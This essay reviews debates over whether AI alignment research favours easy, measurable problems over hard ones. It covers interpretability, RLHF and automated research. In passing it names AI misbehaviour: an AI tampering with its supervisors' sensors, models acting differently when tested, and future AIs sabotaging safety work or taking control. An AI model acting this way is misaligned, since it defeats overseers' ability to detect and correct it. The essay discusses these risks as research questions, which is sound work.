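Exploring is also worth more to people who expect to benefit from a discovery for longer. In the five-person example, exploring costs 2.4 and is worth 1.8 to the explorer, who has only one period left to use the find. With two periods left, it would be worth 3.6, so someone would explore even if nobody else did. Scientists who need a result before a short contract ends presumably have more reason to take the ruby than those with secure jobs.

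Exploration also benefits the group only if better projects are common enough. If only one project in twenty paid 15, instead of one in five, and low-paying projects replaced the others, one person's exploration would cost 4.65 and bring the whole group only 2.25, so the group would do better to stay with the known payoff of 6.

Hoelzemann and colleagues suggest that organisations should sometimes delay releasing middling early results, as companies do when they keep a research team separate from the rest of the firm. They also warn that AI systems trained on uneven records of past research may direct scientists back to well-studied areas, although tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, can also provide information about neglected ones. Withholding results risks hiding a diamond, because outside the laboratory people often can't tell at first whether they have found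 a diamond or a ruby. Groups that saw a diamond earned 99% of the maximum.

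## Whether alignment research is working on the wrong problems

Geneticists who stayed with familiar genes kept getting publishable results, so they had little reason to look elsewhere. Wentworth (2024) accuses alignment researchers of much the same thing in *The Field of AI Alignment*, saying that the large majority of them work on easy problems instead of plausible bottlenecks to humanity's survival.

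He assumes this claim without arguing for it. He says that answering every researcher's defence of their own work would take hundreds of pages, so he links to older essays instead. His essay explains how a field could get into this state, and the explanation could be sound even if alignment research isn't in that state.

### How easy problems could take over a field

Wentworth imagines two new researchers. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, learns why it is hard, sees she is getting nowhere and moves to AI governance. Bob spends the same months on *debate*, a proposal in which AIs argue against each other so a person can judge who is right. He produces some small results and feels he is making progress, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. Bob's results are easy to see, but it is very hard to measure whether his work makes human survival more likely.

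This kind of selection can be very strong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 researchers start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones. Each year 10% of those on hard problems and 80% of those on easy ones produce results, and funders renew only those researchers. After two years, an average of 32 are still working on easy problems and 0.5 on hard ones, so about 98% of the field works on easy problems, though nobody has changed their mind about what matters. But the same thing would happen if the easy problems were also the most important, which Wentworth concedes is possible. The prevalence of tractable work is therefore evidence of what funders reward, but only weak evidence that the work is useless.

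He describes a similar process inside companies. The head of an AI company wants to be first to build AGI and also needs a safety strategy. One adviser thinks alignment is very hard and incompatible with racing, while a second holds views that someone could stretch to permit racing. The company adopts the second adviser's more convenient views, in a version that favors racing more than the adviser does.

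Wentworth also thinks that individual researchers flinch from hard problems. Carol, another invented researcher, notices that an AI could tamper with the sensors its supervisors rely on, so that they never see a problem and can't train it away. She briefly wonders whether anyone could manage without trusting the sensors, sees no way to begin, and goes back to something easier. Afterwards, she may justify this by adding an assumption that removes the difficulty, calling the easier version a useful step, or hoping that the AIs she helps to align will solve the rest. Most often, he thinks, she never asks whether the easier work helps, because the people around her treat it as useful.

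He proposes recruiting people who can see how to start on the hard problems, which he thinks takes roughly the skill of a physics postdoc, with or without the degree. He blames the present situation mainly on recruitment through student clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good. He also wants the new recruits to form a mostly separate community, so that they encourage each other's work on hard problems. A hostile reviewer replies under the essay that he is wrong about the technical background of people in MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, and that much of what he calls streetlighting is sensible prioritisation.

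It is hard to tell whether this remedy works. Wentworth reports that physicists who grasp the hard parts of alignment tend to see places to start immediately. They may be able to solve the problem, or they may have found the part of it that suits the methods they already know, which would be another case of the streetlight effect. Only results that someone else can check would show which is true.

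### Whether researchers could be argued out of a hopeless project

One commenter replied that the researchers he knew, at organisations such as METR and Redwood Research, were intelligent, cared about the real problem, and would want to know if their work obviously couldn't help even if it succeeded. If Wentworth were right, he should be able to convince them that their projects were hopeless, but the commenter was fairly sure that Wentworth couldn't. The commenter also doubted the account of flinching, because in his experience people gain respect by pointing out new difficulties.

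Wentworth answered that researchers often accept his criticism and agree that their project is nowhere near sufficient, but carry on anyway, saying it could still be a useful part of a larger solution. He thinks that making a project fit into a solution nobody has described is itself difficult, and that these researchers haven't done the work it requires.

This is a reasonable answer to the people he describes, but it makes his theory hard to refute. Under his theory, a researcher who rejects his argument is flinching, and so is one who accepts it but finds another reason to continue. The theory would be easier to test if researchers wrote down beforehand what would make them stop.

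Leo Gao, an alignment researcher, agreed that most alignment work on current kinds of AI is basically streetlighting, but thought Wentworth was wrong to condemn the whole field for it. Gao compared the critics with the language researchers who dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern-matchers. Those researchers were right about many of the networks' failures, but the networks still turned out to be major progress. Many academics disliked GPT-2, and almost nobody noticed an early paper showing how predictably models improve with size. Gao estimated that at least 90% of the papers at a leading machine-learning conference contribute nothing towards AGI, yet the field has advanced alarmingly fast.

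Wentworth replied that the popularity of bad work worried him more than the amount. Gao pointed out that the most popular work on making AI more capable had also been the wrong work for a long time. Wentworth's better argument was to ask whether a result would still matter after someone solved the rest of the problem and changed several other things in unpredictable ways. This is a demanding version of the question of transfer. He used it to dismiss nearly everything on Gao's list of promising topics, including model organisms and research on how neural networks generalise, but he didn't explain how each one failed. Another commenter complained that critics of mainstream work repeat the general worry but seldom connect it to the details of a paper.

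### Small improvements or deeper science

In a comment on Google DeepMind's December post, Richard Ngo, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin with a ten-year limit. He added that whole areas of AI safety were no longer even trying to solve misalignment. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind wished Ngo had acknowledged that many people disagree with him about what is needed and think modest improvements can together greatly reduce the risk. Shah said nearly all progress in the world happens that way, so anyone who thinks this approach could work here should generally favour it.

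Ngo then clarified his complaint by dividing the work into three kinds. Political work mainly produces evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders. Engineering work tries to make models more aligned, using whatever methods seem to help. Scientific work, which he wanted more of, could reveal something fundamental about intelligence, and if it succeeded, people would know in advance that it had. He feared that pragmatic interpretability would be intended as engineering but end up as political work. For example, a way to stop models from behaving differently when tested could help developers fix them, or it could just give campaigners better evidence.

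Shah noted that Ngo's "engineering" includes much of what most people call science. He also thought that methods such as chain-of-thought monitoring could be what prevents a catastrophe, even if nobody could be sure of this beforehand.

Behind much of this lies a disagreement about how hard alignment is. Shah thinks of the chance of success as a *logistic curve*, an S-shaped curve that is steep in the middle and flat at both ends:

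*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)),

where *x* stands for everything that affects how well things go. Suppose a set of modest improvements raises *x* by 0.4. If the chance of success was 50%, it rises to about 60%. If it was 1%, it rises only to about 1.5%. Someone who thinks that alignment is extremely hard will therefore see little point in modest improvements, and someone who thinks the outcome is in the balance will see a great deal.

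Ngo doesn't fit this pattern, because he puts the chance of catastrophe below 50%. This surprised Shah, who thought that someone in the middle of the curve should expect many things to help. One of several explanations Shah suggested is that alignment is either very easy or very hard and nobody knows which. If there is a 70% chance that success is 99% likely and a 30% chance that it is 1% likely, success is about 70% likely overall. But the same improvements would then add only about 0.4 percentage points, compared with nearly 8 on a single curve with the same starting odds.

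Another possibility is that people can hardly tell which actions are improvements. This seems closest to Ngo's view. He said that work reliably helps only if it aims at something principled, and he was unsure whether most other work helps, harms or makes no difference. Shah agreed that any part of the field has at least a 10% chance of making things worse, but thought the overall effect was clearly positive. So the two might agree about how difficult alignment is and still disagree about what researchers should do.

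### Galileo's telescope

David Bau, who runs an interpretability laboratory, defends Ngo's scientific work in *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025), answering the December post with a story about glass. By 1600, the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, were making spectacle lenses, which roughly doubled the working life of people who needed them. Bau calls this pragmatic glassmaking. In 1608 a Dutch spectacle-maker applied for a patent on a spyglass. The next year Galileo built his own, improved its magnification from three times to twenty, and showed the Venetian Senate ships fifty miles away. The senators saw its military value and doubled his salary.

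Then Galileo pointed the telescope at the sky, where it had no practical use, and found moons orbiting Jupiter. Bau thinks AI offers a similar opportunity, because people had only one example of rational thought and now have a second, which they can take apart and inspect. He doesn't reject practical work, and his own laboratory studies hidden goals in models. But he thinks the most important work uses interpretability to help people understand more, for instance by teaching them things that only AIs have learned.

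A reader objected that Galileo wasn't idly curious, since he had been thinking about whether the Earth moves round the Sun and hoped the telescope would help answer this. Bau agreed and edited his essay. In Google DeepMind's terms, Galileo had something like a North Star. He had also tried the telescope on ships, where anyone could check what it showed by waiting for them to reach port. This gave people some reason to trust it when he reported moons that nobody had seen before.

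The story therefore supports following curiosity about an important question, using an instrument that has passed an independent test. It isn't good evidence about how often curiosity succeeds, because Bau chose an example in which it did.

Another reader of the December post raised the more basic worry that curiosity had also driven much of the progress that made AI dangerous. Ngo replied that early AI researchers really were trying to understand thought, and that the field gave this up when it began pursuing results that were easy to measure. He admitted that it is easy to fit such explanations to history afterwards.

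### Two scoreboards

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 blog essay by Yogesh, makes the strongest complaint about tests. Interpretability research can be judged by whether people learned how a model works or by whether a method improved some chosen measure, such as the rate of deception. Yogesh thinks that anyone who tries to judge by both will end up judging only by the measure, because studying a model's internals takes extra time and money, and researchers who do it must compete with people who simply changed the prompt. The projects that survive are the ones that did best on the measure, whether or not anyone learned anything from them.

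His example is Anthropic's *natural language autoencoder*, a method from May 2026 that trains a model to translate activations into readable text. Anthropic itself says that nobody can tell which part of an activation produced an explanation, and that the translator may describe things that aren't there. Yogesh thinks the method could fail on both counts, since it doesn't explain the mechanism and could mislead someone who relied on it to detect test awareness.

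Google DeepMind's December post contains a good answer. A new method should beat simpler methods, but an explanation only has to make a prediction that could fail. For instance, some researchers claimed that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses harmful requests. If so, removing that direction should make the model comply. This tests the explanation even if a clever prompt could have produced the same compliance. Researchers could test the translations in a similar way. If a translation indicates that a model suspects it is being tested, changing the relevant activations should change how the model behaves.

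But this doesn't fully address Yogesh's worry, which is mostly about how people choose which work to continue. A fall in the rate of deception is easier to put in a funding application than a confirmed prediction about a mechanism, which takes longer to explain. Google DeepMind's distinction only helps if the people who award money and jobs use it too.

### When alignment work also sells

Ngo (2026), in *What just happened?*, makes the more serious accusation that alignment researchers did much to speed up AI development while believing or claiming that they were making AI safer. His main example is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Alignment researchers at OpenAI developed it partly as a first step towards *scalable oversight*, meaning ways to supervise AIs on tasks that people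 can't easily check.

The method also made language models much more useful. OpenAI's labellers preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model with more than a hundred times as many parameters. One researcher suggested that this comparison exaggerates the effect, because the training targeted those labellers' tastes. Still, the work led fairly directly to ChatGPT, which brought many billions of dollars into AI. Ngo says most of the more ambitious oversight methods that were supposed to follow never did.

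He thinks the problem was how people justified their choices. There are so many possible futures that people can nearly always find one in which the work they already want to do would help. For example, some people argued that faster progress now would prevent a sudden jump later by using up the easy advances. They tended to assume that some other limit, such as the supply of chips, would keep overall progress in check, but others were finding similar reasons to remove those limits.

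The best reply came from Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team and so has a stake in the answer. Marks said he would have made many of the same choices, and that if they had made things worse, he ought to reconsider his career. But he didn't think Ngo had shown this. He argued that AIs as capable as today's could be far more willing to cause havoc, lack any readable reasoning, or be useless at tasks without a clear score, such as investigating an incident. He thinks safety research probably helped prevent this. He also defended starting with RLHF, because researchers need to try the simple method to tell whether a complicated one adds anything.

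Ngo answered that nobody can reliably work out what would have happened otherwise, and that the good outcomes Marks listed were mostly luck. He would rather ask whether people's reasoning was trustworthy. This is a fair question, but his accusation also depends on what would have happened otherwise, because ChatGPT counts against alignment researchers only to the extent that nobody else would soon have built something similar.

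During the discussion, a commenter pointed out that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's most pessimistic founders, had praised an early RLHF paper for measuring how results deteriorate when training pushes too hard towards a learned reward. Ngo said this moved him slightly towards thinking the work had been a reasonable bet at the time.

A real case similar to Alice's also came up in the discussion. In early 2023, a research group in Prague called Alignment of Complex Systems saw several fairly obvious ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them somewhere to write out their thoughts. The group published nothing about them and continued with theory. Researchers get little credit for papers they decide not to write, and one member says the group then had trouble keeping staff and finding money, though its funding improved in 2026.

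### Different lamps

These critics all warn against doing what is easy, but they mean different things by it. Wentworth means experiments on current language models, which produce results within months. Google DeepMind's team means elegant work that no outside test can contradict. Yogesh worries about measures that are easy to improve, and Ngo worries about research that companies want anyway.

The two sides disagree sharply about whether research like interpretability faces the hard problem or avoids it. Wentworth told Gao that interpretability looked quite close to what he wanted alignment research to be, and that it could plausibly handle the core problems if it had about ten times as long as there seems to be. After spending years on ambitious interpretability, Google DeepMind concluded that much of its own effort was the mistake researchers should avoid.

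Both could be right about the people they have in mind. Someone trained in computer science may be more comfortable running experiments than working for a year without a result, while the reverse may be true of a mathematician. "Work on hard problems" and "test your ideas" are each useful advice for people inclined to do the opposite, but people who already work that way can use the same advice as an excuse not to change.

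### What headcounts could settle

The estimates in these arguments of how many people work on what are mostly impressions. One commenter on Wentworth's essay had met between 100 and 200 people who worked mainly on AI safety and thought the vast majority were doing comfortable things. The commenter who defended METR and Redwood thought about 90% of the alignment researchers he knew were doing work that looked good for the real problem. The two had met different people, but they might also have judged the same people differently, so a count might not resolve the dispute.

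Google DeepMind's team has the impression that most interpretability researchers prefer curiosity-driven work. The team finds it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering is overcrowded, because researchers often talk about that goal but it is less clear how many pursue it.

Even an accurate count would leave the main question open. Suppose each doubling of the number of people on a problem adds the same amount of progress, and that *w* is the value of that progress. One more person then adds value in proportion to

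*w* / *n*,

where *n* is the number already there. If 900 people work on experiments with current models and 100 on theory, a newcomer should choose theory unless progress on the experiments is more than nine times as valuable. Someone who thinks theory is the only real hope and someone who thinks it is 5% as valuable as the experiments can accept the same count and give opposite advice.

The formula also assumes that people working on the hard problem make some progress, but Alice made none. If nine out of ten newcomers to theory would have her experience, the tenth has to be ten times as productive to make up for it. Newcomers' abilities therefore matter at least as much as the number of people working on the problem, and trying for a few months, as Alice did, is one of the few ways to learn about those abilities.

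The argument from neglect is still a good one for funders, who can support several approaches at once. One commenter, responding to a defence of mainstream work, thought that such work was valuable but that theory was far more neglected, so an extra researcher would do more good working on theory. A funder who is unsure which side is right has good reason to support both, especially if one would end without that funding.

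### When machines do the measurable work

AI systems are starting to change this calculation. Google DeepMind's team says researchers have made some investigations systematic enough for AI agents to carry out, and *AuditBench* used an agent to search for hidden behaviours thousands of times. Agents can do this work because a program or another model can score each attempt. If they get much better at it, projects with a clear proxy task will take researchers little effort, and the work that nobody knows how to score will hold them up.

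In a hypothetical ten-week project, experiments take eight weeks and researchers spend the other two deciding what to test and whether the result means anything. If agents make the experiments ten times faster, the project takes 2.8 weeks. The share of time spent on judgement rises from 20% to about 71%, and even infinitely fast experiments couldn't bring the total below two weeks.

Weak proxy tasks are more dangerous when experiments are easy to run. If 90% of real advances and 10% of useless methods pass a task, it works fairly well when one method in five is a real advance. But an agent that generates thousands of methods may produce a smaller share of real advances. If only one in a hundred is real, about eleven useless methods will pass for every real advance.

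The search rule supports the same conclusion. Automation makes the easy places even easier to search, so it makes sense for machines to search them first and thoroughly. After that, anything still missing is more likely to be somewhere harder to search, and people should spend their own time there.

The conclusion would fail if AIs became equally good at judgement. Marks hopes for some of this. He plans for each generation of AI to help make the next one safe, and he expects much of the help to involve tasks that people can't score reliably, such as writing an accurate incident report. The plan works only if each generation is capable enough to help and doesn't sabotage the work. Ngo objects that developers can't reliably tell how close an AI is to taking control, so the plan could appear to succeed until it suddenly failed. He also expects any method that makes AIs better at alignment research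 to make them better at capabilities research.

Companies will pay for some of the measurable work anyway. Drawing on an essay by the researcher Wei Dai, the commenter Raemon distinguished *legible* problems, which executives and politicians can understand, from *illegible* ones. Companies tend to fix legible problems once they cause trouble, so solving them early helps less than it seems to. Illegible problems get years of attention only if someone starts before there is pressure to. Another commenter replied that a company may care enough to work on a problem without caring enough to wait until it is solved. He thought the argument was overstated but agreed that safety researchers make less difference on legible problems than they expect.

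He also concluded, more usefully, that making problems legible is especially valuable. Evaluation awareness, for example, was mostly a theoretical worry until models began to show it in 2025, and Anthropic has since tried to measure its effect on several new models. Turning a vague worry into a good proxy task lets both companies and machines work on it. Creating the proxy task is much harder to automate than the work that follows, because nobody can judge a proxy until they know what it is meant to represent.

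### Signs that convenience is driving the choice

Researchers and funders can't observe motives directly, but they can watch for patterns such as a justification that keeps changing. If a project was first justified as a way to help detect deception, then as a way to improve methods in general, and now mainly as good training for the team, the wish to continue it probably came before the reasons. Ngo suggests that people publish the beliefs a decision depends on, then say publicly if those beliefs turn out to be false or if the decision comes to depend on different ones.

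An assumption made just when the problem gets hard is also suspect. Carol could assume that the sensors are trustworthy and do good work on the rest of the problem. This is acceptable if she says what difficulty she has assumed away and has some idea of who will deal with it. Similarly, anyone who calls a project part of a larger solution should be able to describe what the other parts would have to do.

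Funders can ask what would happen if they refused a grant. If an AI company would soon do the same work to improve its product, the money buys little extra safety, however well the project goes. Funders should also look at which grants they renew. If every renewed project reported steady progress, they are probably selecting for researchers like Bob. Paying someone like Alice to write up why she got stuck would cost little and could save the next person who tries the problem several months.

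Newcomers are particularly at risk of copying a respected team's research setting without understanding why the team chose it. One commenter on Ngo's essay thought that many junior researchers had wasted their time on *AI control*, which tries to keep an AI from doing harm even if it is misaligned. In his view, they didn't fully understand the specific reasons behind the choices of the team that popularised the subject, and short grants and training programmes pushed them to start building almost at once. He thought some should have spent six weeks reading first.

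Hard problems can also attract researchers for the wrong reason, because a researcher who can never fail a test is in a comfortable position. Marks accuses Ngo of glamorising work whose progress is hard to see. A reader of the December post reasonably proposed that researchers may go without a proxy task if they can explain why their problem makes one hard to find and why they expect further work to be worthwhile anyway. After a few months, Alice could have explained why a proxy task was hard to find, but she stopped because she couldn't explain why further work would be worthwhile.
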